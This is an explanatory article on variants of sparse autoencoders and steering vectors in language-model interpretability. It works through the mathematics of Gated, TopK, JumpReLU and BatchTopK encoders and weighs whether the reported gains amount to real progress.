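# Small Variants of Sparse Autoencoders and Steering Vectors: Duplicated Effort or Cumulative Progress?

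## The two methods and the papers that followed them

Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors are two techniques for working with the internal states of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will match a concept a person can recognise. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the internal state while the model runs to change what it writes. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Much of the interest in them comes from AI safety, where people want to detect and correct dangerous behaviour inside a model before it appears in the output.

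Both methods became popular in 2023. Since then, researchers have published dozens of variants, which keep the purpose and general form of an earlier method but change part of it. To an outsider, it isn't obvious whether these small changes add up to better tools or whether many groups are redoing much the same work.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called its *activation*, and the layer computes an update and adds it to the list. The list's length $d$ is usually in the thousands (2,304 for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that SAE researchers use a lot). It is convenient to treat an activation as a point, or an arrow, in a space of $d$ dimensions.

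Reading an activation one number at a time works badly, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual alternative, the *linear representation hypothesis*, under which a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in the space of activations. If that is right, adding $v$ to an activation $x$ pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the dot product $v^\top x$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present in $x$. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

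The standard explanation for why single neurons respond to a mix of concepts is *superposition*, in which the model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. As long as only a few concepts are present at any moment, the small overlaps between their directions do little harm. Each neuron then takes part in representing many concepts.

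Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. They also note that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so an interpretable dictionary doesn't confirm the theory behind it. Most of the difficulty in judging SAE variants arises because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can score an SAE by checking its dictionary against that list.

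### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so an entry of $z$ can be exactly off. Each entry is a *latent*: it has a strength on the current input (its value in $z$) and a fixed direction (its column in the matrix $W_D$). The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of whichever latents are on, plus a constant. In the original recipe, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out as the baseline for their benchmark, training minimises

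$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

over a large number of activations. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' strengths, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the training will give up for a sparser $z$.

The goal is for few latents to be on, but gradient descent can't use a penalty on their number, because the count doesn't change when a strength changes slightly. The L1 penalty on the strengths is a substitute that it can use, but it has two side effects. First, training could lower the penalty without turning any latents off, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing every direction at length one. Second, and harder to fix, the penalty pushes latents to represent a concept as weaker than it is, even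 when they have picked out the right concept. This is called *shrinkage*, and several later variants began as attempts to fix it.

Two numbers describe the result. *L0* is the average number of latents active on an input, so lower means sparser. *Reconstruction fidelity* is how closely the output matches the original, either as squared error or by its effect on the model's predictions. For the second, researchers run the language model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and compute the *loss recovered*:

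$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the unmodified model's error in predicting the next token (its cross-entropy loss), $H^*$ is the error with the reconstruction substituted, and $H_0$ is the error with the activation set to zero. A score of 1 means the substitution did not increase the error, and 0 means it increased the error as much as zeroing the activation did. The score can stay high even when the error rises noticeably. For example, if the error were 2.0 for the unmodified model, 10 with the activation set to zero and 2.2 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction would have raised the error by a tenth, but the loss recovered would still be 97.5 per cent.

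Fidelity and L0 have to be read together, because reconstruction is easier when more latents can be active. Researchers therefore train several SAEs at different sparsities and plot the best fidelity a method reaches at each L0, which gives the *sparsity-fidelity curve*. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most proposed improvements to the original SAE aimed at a better curve. As an example of how this aim can go wrong, they describe an SAE with unlimited latents that keeps one for every activation it will ever see. It could reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

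### Probes and steering vectors

An SAE needs no labels, but when examples with and without a particular concept are available, a *linear probe* is a much simpler tool. It is a classifier that computes $w^\top x + b$ from the activation and predicts that the concept is present when the result is above zero. Training finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best separate the labelled examples, such as harmful requests from harmless ones. A good probe shows that the information can be read from the activation, but not that the model uses it.

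Steering intervenes on the activation instead of reading it:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the procedure into choosing a concept, computing a vector for it, and adding that vector at selected layers while the model generates text. The model's weights don't change, so switching the vector off restores the old behaviour. The strength needs tuning by hand, and the usable range is often narrow.

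The formula doesn't specify how to obtain $v$, and nearly all the variety in steering research comes from different ways of doing so. A common choice is the *difference in means*, the average activation on examples with a trait minus the average on examples without it. The direction of any SAE latent can also serve as a steering vector. The two methods are therefore alternatives on some tasks, and SAE variants can be tested on steering, independently of how well they reconstruct activations.

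### How many variants, and how fast

Sparse dictionaries are much older than language models; neuroscientists were fitting them to natural images in the 1990s. GreaterWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of forum posts, shows the sequence for language models. An interim report on taking features out of superposition with SAEs appeared on 13 December 2022, and a replication followed in June 2023. The paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues that later work usually cites came out that September, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the AI company Anthropic, followed on 5 October.

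The best-known sparse autoencoder variants all date from 2024. The Gated SAE, dated 25 April on GreaterWrong, determines whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. TopK (June) keeps only the $k$ strongest latents. JumpReLU (19 July) learns a threshold for each latent. BatchTopK (December) sets one limit on active latents for a whole batch of inputs, and Matryoshka (also December) nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

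The five variants appeared in about eight months, but the groups behind them overlapped. The bibliography of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, shows that six people worked on both Gated and JumpReLU, and that Neel Nanda co-wrote the papers on every variant except TopK. Some of the apparent duplication is therefore a small group of researchers revising its own work.

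The full list is longer. Karvonen and colleagues sort ten variants by the part they change:

| Part changed | Variants |
|---|---|
| Network structure | Gated, Switch |
| Activation function | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, ProLU, Feature Choice |
| Loss function | P-anneal, Matryoshka, Feature-Aligned |

Can, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) announced the *SAEBench* benchmark on the LessWrong forum that December. Their list of nine improvements also included the Layer Group SAE, and they asked how well any of them worked. One reason for so many variants is that training them costs little. In the comments, Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each with about 16,000 latents and at a different sparsity, cost around one dollar, and thought this scale large enough to validate ideas such as BatchTopK or Matryoshka. Finding out whether a new loss function helps anyone costs more than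 trying it out.

Researchers have continued to publish new variants. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers newer ones such as AdaptiveK, which predicts how many latents each input needs, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) adds another change to the training. Barez and colleagues cite this pace as one reason for caution about the evidence, because new designs appear faster than researchers study and replicate the existing ones.

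Steering has a similar but less clearly defined history. Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, and an August 2023 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues made the approach popular. By July 2026, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) cited methods that rotate the activation, rescale it, or adapt the vector to each input. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) added another method in October.

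There is no clean count of variants for either method, but there are two rough counts of papers. Lamsiyah and colleagues classified 138 SAE studies, up to 12 October 2026, by main topic. Ostermann and colleagues searched for the word "steer" in abstracts from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and from the main computational-linguistics conferences.

| Year | SAE studies in the survey | Of these, mainly on dictionary design | Abstracts containing "steer" |
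|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | 3 |
| 2021 | – | – | 4 |
| 2022 | – | – | 17 |
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| 2024 | 18 | 5 | 71 |
| 2025 | 53 | 12 | 188 |
| 2026 (part) | 66 | 10 | – |

Both columns of totals need careful reading. The survey warns that its totals are not a growth curve, because it searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards and dates preprints by their later publication. The steering search includes abstracts that use the word in another sense, and it can't separate new recipes from applications of old ones. Still, the steering count rose almost sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, while the number of abstracts mentioning prompts in the same search rose a little more than twofold, so general growth in language-model research doesn't account for the difference.

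Only 28 of the 138 SAE studies, about a fifth, are mainly about dictionary design. The rest mostly apply SAEs, test them or interpret what they produce. Even if small variants are a waste, they are a minority of the effort in this sample.

AI tools are also making papers easier to produce. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, report 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. They think these tools are probably part of the reason for the increase, though they don't try to separate their effect from the growth of the field. Meanwhile, enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga recalls great excitement in 2023 and especially 2024, followed by conversations with people who say that SAEs don't work, and calls the reversal an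 overcorrection.

### Refinement, redundancy and the places a gain can show

A variant counts here as a *refinement* if it improves task outcomes, resource use or reliability by more than chance and tuning explain, or if later work needs it. It counts as a *redundancy* if removing it from the record would leave results, tools and knowledge about the same. Neither label depends on novelty, so a method with a new formula can be redundant, and a trivial change can be a refinement if it saves everyone a week of tuning. For many variants, nobody has run the comparison that would show which label applies.

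The condition about chance and tuning matters because a small lead can come from either. Training an SAE involves random choices, fixed by a number called the *seed*, and different seeds give somewhat different scores. Inventors also tend to know their own method's settings better than the baseline's.

How much a gain means also depends on how it was measured. L0 and loss recovered are *proxy metrics*, easily computed numbers that researchers use in place of what they care about. A *diagnostic test* comes closer by checking whether latents match known concepts. One such test looks for a latent that should fire on every word beginning with S but does not fire on some of them because a more specific latent fires instead. A *task outcome* is success at a job that exists outside the method, such as detecting harmful requests or removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model while leaving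 the rest intact.

A gain in one of these places may not carry over to another, and a change that helps one task can hurt another, so any claim that a method is better has to specify the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of latents that track which language a text is in. Strengthening that information helps make a model answer in a chosen language, but removing it improves the results of a search engine that should match documents by meaning across languages.

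A variant might teach us something about language models without helping with any job, so a purely practical standard would be too narrow. This is why the definition of redundancy mentions knowledge and the definition of refinement counts whatever later work needs. But a better score on the sparsity-fidelity curve is not knowledge about language models until someone shows what we can learn from the extra fidelity.

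The June 2023 replication of the first SAE report offered no new method, but it was useful because a result that other researchers can reproduce is less likely to depend on one team's code or luck. A near-duplicate variant can be useful in the same way if the researchers rerun the earlier method under matched conditions and report how it performed. If they compare the variant only with a weak baseline, on a model and metric they chose themselves, readers get neither a new method nor a check on the earlier one.

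## What the mathematics says about four SAE variants

Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs all keep the linear decoder of the original design and change the encoder's rule for which latents are active. After training, Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs compute the same kind of function, and TopK SAEs compute a closely related one. The four variants differ mostly in how they are trained.

### Shrinkage and the two jobs of the ReLU

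Take an SAE with a single latent whose direction is already correct, and an activation in which the concept has strength 1. With the L1 coefficient at 1, the original loss for a latent strength $f$ is

$$(1-f)^2 + f$$

The derivative is $-2(1-f)+1$, which is zero at $f = 1/2$. The SAE therefore minimises its loss by outputting half the true strength, even though it could reconstruct the input perfectly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain shrinkage. For a true strength $a$ and a coefficient $\lambda$, the same calculation gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every active latent. With $\lambda = 1$, it reduces a strength of 10 by 5 per cent and a strength of 1 by half.

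The ReLU has a related problem that would remain even without the penalty. Its cut-off decides whether a latent is on, and is also the zero point from which the latent's strength is measured. The Gated paper shows the conflict with a toy case. The activation's projection onto the latent's direction is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the concept is absent, and has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. A cut-off at 0 measures strength correctly, but the latent then fires half the time when the concept is absent. A cut-off at 1 reduces these false alarms to about 16 per cent, but the output is then the distance above 1, so projections of 1.5 and 2.5 come out as 0.5 and 1.5. Doubling the output corrects the average, but the same two projections then come out as 1 and 3.

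### The Gated encoder is a JumpReLU

The Gated SAE does the two jobs with separate calculations. For one latent, leaving out a constant that the full version subtracts from $x$ first, the encoder is

$$z = \mathbb{1}[\,w \cdot x + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\,] \times \mathrm{ReLU}(e^{r}\, w \cdot x + b_{\text{mag}})$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, which switches the latent on or off. The ReLU factor sets the latent's activation strength. Both factors use the same weights $w$ and differ only in scale and offset, so the design adds only two numbers per latent to the original SAE.

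The loss is more complicated. With $\pi = W_{\text{gate}}x + b_{\text{gate}}$ for the values that go into the gates, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 + \|x-\hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2$$

Gradient descent can't use a penalty on the gate's on-off output, just as it can't use a count of active latents, so the L1 penalty applies to the gate's value before the on-off step. On its own, that penalty would tend to close every gate. The last term counteracts this by penalizing the error when the activation is reconstructed from the gate values alone. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so these shrunken values can't distort the dictionary. The Gated SAE corrects shrinkage by taking its final latent strengths from the other factor, which the L1 penalty doesn't apply to. Training requires a second pass through the decoder, which adds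 about half to the compute of each step.

In an appendix to the same paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that this encoder reduces to a single threshold. Let $u = e^{r}\, w\cdot x + b_{\text{mag}}$, the quantity inside the ReLU. Because $e^r$ is positive, multiplying the gate's condition by it changes nothing:

$$e^{r}\, w\cdot x + e^{r} b_{\text{gate}} > 0$$

Now replace $e^{r}\, w\cdot x$ with $u - b_{\text{mag}}$ and rearrange:

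$$u > b_{\text{mag}} - e^{r} b_{\text{gate}} = \theta$$

The latent is on when $u$ exceeds $\theta$, and its strength is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. For a positive $\theta$ this is the JumpReLU function, which returns $u$ above the threshold and 0 below it. (If $\theta$ is zero or negative, the gate never blocks anything and the encoder is an ordinary ReLU.)

As a numerical check, let $e^r = 2$, $b_{\text{gate}} = -1$ and $b_{\text{mag}} = 0$, so that $\theta = 0 - 2\times(-1) = 2$. If $w\cdot x = 0.8$, the gate's value is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ and it stays shut. In the other form, $u = 2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ is below 2, so both forms give 0. If $w\cdot x = 1.5$, the gate's value is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$, so it opens and the strength is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. In the other form, $u = 3$ is above 2 and passes unchanged, so both forms give 3.

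The April 2024 paper that introduced the Gated SAE already contained the encoder of the JumpReLU SAE, which followed in July. The activation function is older still. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) lists three names for it: TRec, from a 2014 paper on autoencoders; JumpReLU, from a 2019 paper on defending networks against adversarial attacks; and ProLU, which Glen Taggart proposed for SAEs in parallel with the Gated work. Most of this work would be duplication if a variant consisted only of its activation function.

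### Training a threshold that has no gradient

What was new in July was the training. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own learned threshold and penalise the number of active latents directly:

$$z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0$$

Each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss whatever its strength, so shrinking it doesn't lower the penalty. The Gated SAE's extra loss term and second decoder pass are also absent.

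The threshold $\theta$ is hard to train by gradient descent because it appears only inside step functions. For almost any single input, a slight change in $\theta$ leaves the same latents on with the same strengths, so the gradient is zero. *Jumping Ahead* gets around this with a *straight-through estimator*, which keeps the real step function when computing the output but substitutes an invented slope when computing gradients. This slope is zero except in a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold, where it is $-1/\varepsilon$ for the count of active latents and $-\theta/\varepsilon$ for the latent's strength.

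This might look arbitrary, but it has a good justification. The loss on one input is flat in $\theta$ with a sudden jump, while the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly. If the threshold rises a little, the inputs whose pre-activation $u$ (the encoder's value before thresholding) lay just above it lose the latent. Each of them saves $\lambda$ and pays something in reconstruction. The gradient of the average loss is therefore

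$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I \mid u = \theta\,] - \lambda\big)\, p(\theta)$$

where $I$ is the rise in squared error from switching the latent off at the threshold, and $p(\theta)$ is the density of inputs there.

Suppose the latent's direction has length one, and let $e$ be the amount of the activation along that direction that the other latents leave unexplained. Switching the latent off changes the squared error from $(e-\theta)^2$ to $e^2$, a rise of $2\theta e - \theta^2$. It also lowers the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, switching the latent off for an input with $e = 0.5$ raises the error by 0.25, more than the 0.1 reduction in penalty, so inputs like this push the threshold down. For an input with $e = 0.3$, the error rises by only 0.05, which pushes the threshold up. Training settles where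 these opposing effects balance.

The invented slopes give a standard statistical estimate of this gradient, which averages $I - \lambda$ over the batch inputs that fall inside the window. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few inputs fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide, because it includes inputs far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on $\varepsilon = 0.001$ after rescaling the activations to a mean squared length of one.

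In a JumpReLU SAE, the count penalty affects only the thresholds, and reconstruction error alone trains the other parameters. In a Gated SAE, the L1 penalty also affects $w$, which the gate shares with the strength calculation. Two SAEs with the same encoder function can therefore get different gradients from the same data.

### TopK, BatchTopK and the moving threshold

TopK drops the penalty altogether. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero:

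$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_E(x - b_D)), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$$

The idea behind TopK comes from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. In practice, training also uses a small auxiliary loss term to revive latents that have stopped firing. TopK repairs shrinkage and lets researchers choose L0 directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it. To test whether it repairs shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the set of active latents in trained SAEs, then searched for strengths that would reconstruct better. The better strengths were higher on average in ReLU SAEs, as expected from shrinkage, but not in TopK SAEs.

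TopK is also a threshold rule, but its threshold varies by token. It lies between the $k$-th largest pre-activation and the next one, so whether a latent is on depends on the other latents' pre-activations as well as its own. Every token gets exactly $k$ active latents, however much information it carries. Gao and colleagues noted this limitation and suggested constraining the average number per token instead.

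Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, did that. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations in the whole batch, wherever they fall, and trains on the same reconstruction loss as TopK. With $k = 2$ and two tokens, both methods keep four values:

| Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
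| 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0.5 | 1 |

L0 is 2 either way. But if the directions are at right angles and the values are accurate, TopK increases the squared error on the upper token by $3^2 = 9$ by dropping the 3, and reduces it by only $0.5^2 = 0.25$ on the lower token by keeping the 0.5.

The drawback is that a token's latents now depend on which other tokens share its batch, which makes no sense when someone wants to examine a single sentence. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training. They take the smallest value that survives in each batch and average it over many batches:

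$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

From then on the SAE zeroes every value below $\theta$ and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. In the example, the smallest surviving value is 1, and a threshold of 1 keeps the same four values. In general, the two selections match only approximately. If a second batch had a smallest surviving value of 2, $\theta$ would be the average, 1.5, and the lower token in the table would have no active latents.

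This conversion is now common practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, describe it as part of how BatchTopK works, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same two steps for every SAE it trains.

A shared threshold is also no restriction if the decoder directions can have different lengths. Multiplying a latent's pre-activation by a positive number and dividing its decoder direction by the same number scales the threshold by that number and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Any set of separate thresholds can therefore be rescaled to a single value. If every decoder direction must have length one, this rescaling isn't possible, and the shared threshold is a real restriction.

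Converting plain TopK to a fixed threshold works less well. When Gao and colleagues did this after training, reconstruction was as good as with TopK if the threshold left fewer latents active than in training, but worse if it left more active. Training with several values of $k$ at once nearly removed the difference.

### Sparsity rules as assumptions about the data

The activation functions also have a common origin. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, start from sparse coding, the older problem of finding a sparse $z$ for a given dictionary by minimising half the squared error plus $\lambda R(z)$, where $R$ is some measure of how far $z$ is from sparse. They take one step of a standard algorithm for this problem, starting from $z = 0$, and make its matrices learnable. The result is an SAE encoder, and the choice of $R$ determines its activation function. For a single latent, the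 step amounts to minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z-u)^2 + \lambda R(z), \qquad z \ge 0$$

If $R$ is the L1 penalty, the answer is $u - \lambda$, or zero if that is negative. The shrinkage is $\lambda$ rather than $\lambda/2$ because the squared error carries a factor of one half. If $R$ counts active latents, keeping the latent at its full value adds $\lambda$ to the loss and zeroing it adds $u^2/2$, so the best rule is a JumpReLU, which keeps $u$ unchanged when it exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ and zeroes it otherwise. With $\lambda = 2$, the JumpReLU threshold is 2, so a pre-activation of 3 stays 3, while the L1 version reduces it to 1. A strict limit of $k$ active latents gives TopK.

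The derivation also shows that none of the four variants allows negative strengths. A pair of opposites such as male and female therefore needs two latents, where one signed latent might be enough. The mathematical comparison led Zhu and colleagues to drop this restriction in their own variant, AbsTopK, which the earlier papers had not tried.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) interpret minimizing the same losses as finding the most probable latents given the data. The squared error corresponds to how well the latents explain the activation, and the sparsity rule corresponds to a *prior*, an assumption about which latents were likely before seeing the activation. They derive the prior from the penalty or constraint alone, without considering the encoder.

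| SAE | Assumed number of active latents per token | Assumed strength of an active latent |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Not specified separately | Small values more likely than large ones |
| TopK | Exactly $k$ | All values in a range equally likely |
| JumpReLU with L0 | Varies, with no set average | All values in a range equally likely |
| BatchTopK | Varies, with average $k$ | All values in a range equally likely |

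The L1 penalty causes shrinkage because it amounts to expecting small strengths, which moves the estimate towards zero. The other rules don't favour some strengths over others.

All four variants also assume that the latents on one token are independent of those on the next and follow the same distribution throughout a text. Lubana and colleagues measured real activations and found that the number of dimensions needed to describe them grows as a text goes on, and that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. The work of 2024 repeatedly refined the assumption about how many latents a token needs, but kept the more doubtful one about independence and a constant distribution.

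SAE variants also differ in the shape of the region where a latent fires. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) observe that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK latent fires only if its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, so its region depends on angle. Doubling $x - b_D$ doubles every pre-activation and leaves the top $k$ the same, but it could push more latents over a fixed threshold. TopK's fixed $k$ also fits badly when some concepts occupy one dimension and others, such as the days of the week, occupy two or more. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that different SAEs are not interchangeable.

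That conclusion applies more to comparing TopK with the other variants than to comparing Gated with JumpReLU, which can have the same regions. It is also uncertain how much one can infer about an SAE's assumptions from its encoder. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that an encoder's form generally implies a joint condition on which concepts occur and how the model mixes them into activations. One usually can't separate this condition into a claim about the concepts and a claim about the mixing.

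### What equivalence leaves open

The equivalence means that a Gated SAE's encoder can't express anything that a JumpReLU SAE's encoder can't, so expressiveness is not a reason to prefer the Gated variant. It also means that the same code can run trained Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs.

The mathematics doesn't show that training each variant will find the same dictionary. In a direct test in the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU SAE, froze it, and then learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's strength. The resulting SAE has the Gated architecture and no longer shrinks the latents' strengths. Yet it closed only a small part of the reconstruction gap between the ReLU SAE and a Gated SAE trained from scratch, so most of the improvement must have come from better directions. *Jumping Ahead* later reported differences between JumpReLU and Gated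 SAEs in reconstruction and in how many latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens.

Training methods also differ in how reliably they reach a chosen sparsity. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs towards an L0 of 256 while adding noise to the pre-activations. L0 ended at 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels, and overshot the target by 30 per cent at another setting. TopK and BatchTopK fix L0 by construction. Under such conditions, researchers who didn't check the final L0 would be comparing the methods at different sparsities.

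Even a single variant can learn different dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on synthetic activations made from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. When they fixed L0 at 5, the trained SAE mixed features together but had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features, so minimising the loss would not recover those features. They then varied L0 during training, ending at the correct value of 11. The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 recovered the true features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong features at the end, although both had the same encoder, loss and final L0.

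## What the inventors' own experiments found

The researchers who introduced each of the four variants trained SAEs of the new and older kinds at several sparsities and compared the sparsity-fidelity curves. Most also tested how easy the latents were to interpret. The table sorts their reported results by kind of gain.

| Variant | Fidelity | Tuning | Training cost | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
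| Gated | About half the L0 of ReLU at many sites | Needs a search for the L1 coefficient | Up to 50% more per step than ReLU | No clear difference from ReLU |
| TopK | Better than ReLU, comparable to Gated | Sets L0 directly | Needs a partial sort | Better than ReLU on two automated tests |
| JumpReLU | Better than Gated, equal to TopK or slightly better | Needs a search, or a loss with a target L0 | One pass, no sort | No clear difference from Gated or TopK |
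| BatchTopK | Better than TopK, mixed against JumpReLU | Sets average L0 directly | Needs a partial sort | Not tested |

Moving from ReLU to Gated or TopK SAEs greatly improved fidelity. Later variants improved it only slightly, and nobody showed that they made latents clearly easier to interpret.

### Gated against a larger ReLU baseline

Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU baseline 50 per cent more latents than the Gated SAE (196,608 against 131,072 at most sites), because a Gated SAE takes more compute to train than a ReLU SAE of the same size. They used a one-layer model, GELU-1L, and two larger ones, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the larger models they trained SAEs at three kinds of site: the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens; the outputs of MLP layers, which process each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both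 kinds of layer add their results.

The Gated SAEs had a better trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered than the ReLU SAEs at every site in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites in Gemma-7B. At many sites they recovered the same share of the loss with about half as many active latents. After layer 20 of Gemma-7B, for example, a ReLU SAE on the residual stream recovered 97.15 per cent of the loss with an average of 27.8 active latents (its L0), and a Gated SAE recovered 97.14 per cent with an average of 12.3.

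The comparison is less fair at some other sites, because many of the baseline's latents were dead (they had practically stopped firing). After layer 6, a Gated SAE with an L0 of 4.3 matched a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 25.4, but 61 per cent of the ReLU SAE's latents were dead. Although nominally larger, the ReLU SAE had about 76,000 working latents against the Gated SAE's 128,000. Another ReLU SAE, trained with the same L1 coefficient and a slightly higher learning rate, had only 17 per cent of its latents still alive. Poor training of the baseline probably explains some of the sixfold gap in L0.

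The layer-20 result is more reliable, since 88 per cent of the baseline's latents were alive there. The paper also lists three Gated runs at that site with identical settings, which roughly show how much results vary. Substituting their reconstructions raised the language model's prediction error by 0.23 to 0.25, while the ReLU SAE with about the same L0 raised it by 0.49. The difference between the two methods is far larger than the variation among the Gated runs.

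### Why fixing shrinkage was not enough

Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated SAE to fix shrinkage, but their test with a frozen ReLU SAE showed that fixing shrinkage explains little of the gain. They ran the test only on GELU-1L, with dictionaries of equal size. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI independently found something similar. Optimising the latent strengths of trained ReLU SAEs noticeably improved reconstruction but closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. Two teams with different code, language models and variants therefore agree that the L1 penalty does harm beyond causing shrinkage.

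The evidence that the new variants learn much better dictionaries is weaker. In an appendix to the Gated paper, the team tested the dictionaries separately by replacing the trained encoders with a slower search algorithm that chose latents and their strengths for each activation. Gated dictionaries did better at most sparsities, but the best one was only marginally better than the best ReLU dictionary, which came from an SAE trained at a much higher L0. Gated encoders came closer than ReLU encoders to what the search achieved with the same dictionary. Much of the gain may therefore come from encoders that pick latents better, so people who only want the dictionary, for example to use its directions as steering vectors, may benefit less.

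A simpler change might also have closed part of the gap. ReLU SAEs leave many latents weakly active, which raises L0 without improving reconstruction much. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged that pruning these latents after training might make ReLU SAEs more competitive, and Gao and colleagues later found that this sometimes works. Training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and then applying TopK or a fixed threshold could give better results than using a stronger penalty. The standard ReLU SAE in these comparisons was therefore not the best baseline that the old training method could produce.

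### TopK on GPT-2 small and GPT-4

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, Gated and ProLU on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU and ProLU at a given L0 and about as well as Gated. With 131,072 latents, it also degraded the model's predictions the least.

They then trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7 per cent of the latents were dead. For comparison, they cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. This made very large SAEs look practical. When the team removed parts of the recipe one at a time, they found that the fall in dead latents came mostly from two changes other than TopK. They had started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, and they had added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. On GPT-2 small,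 the ReLU, Gated and ProLU baselines had about as few dead latents as TopK, or fewer, because the team periodically reset the dead ones.

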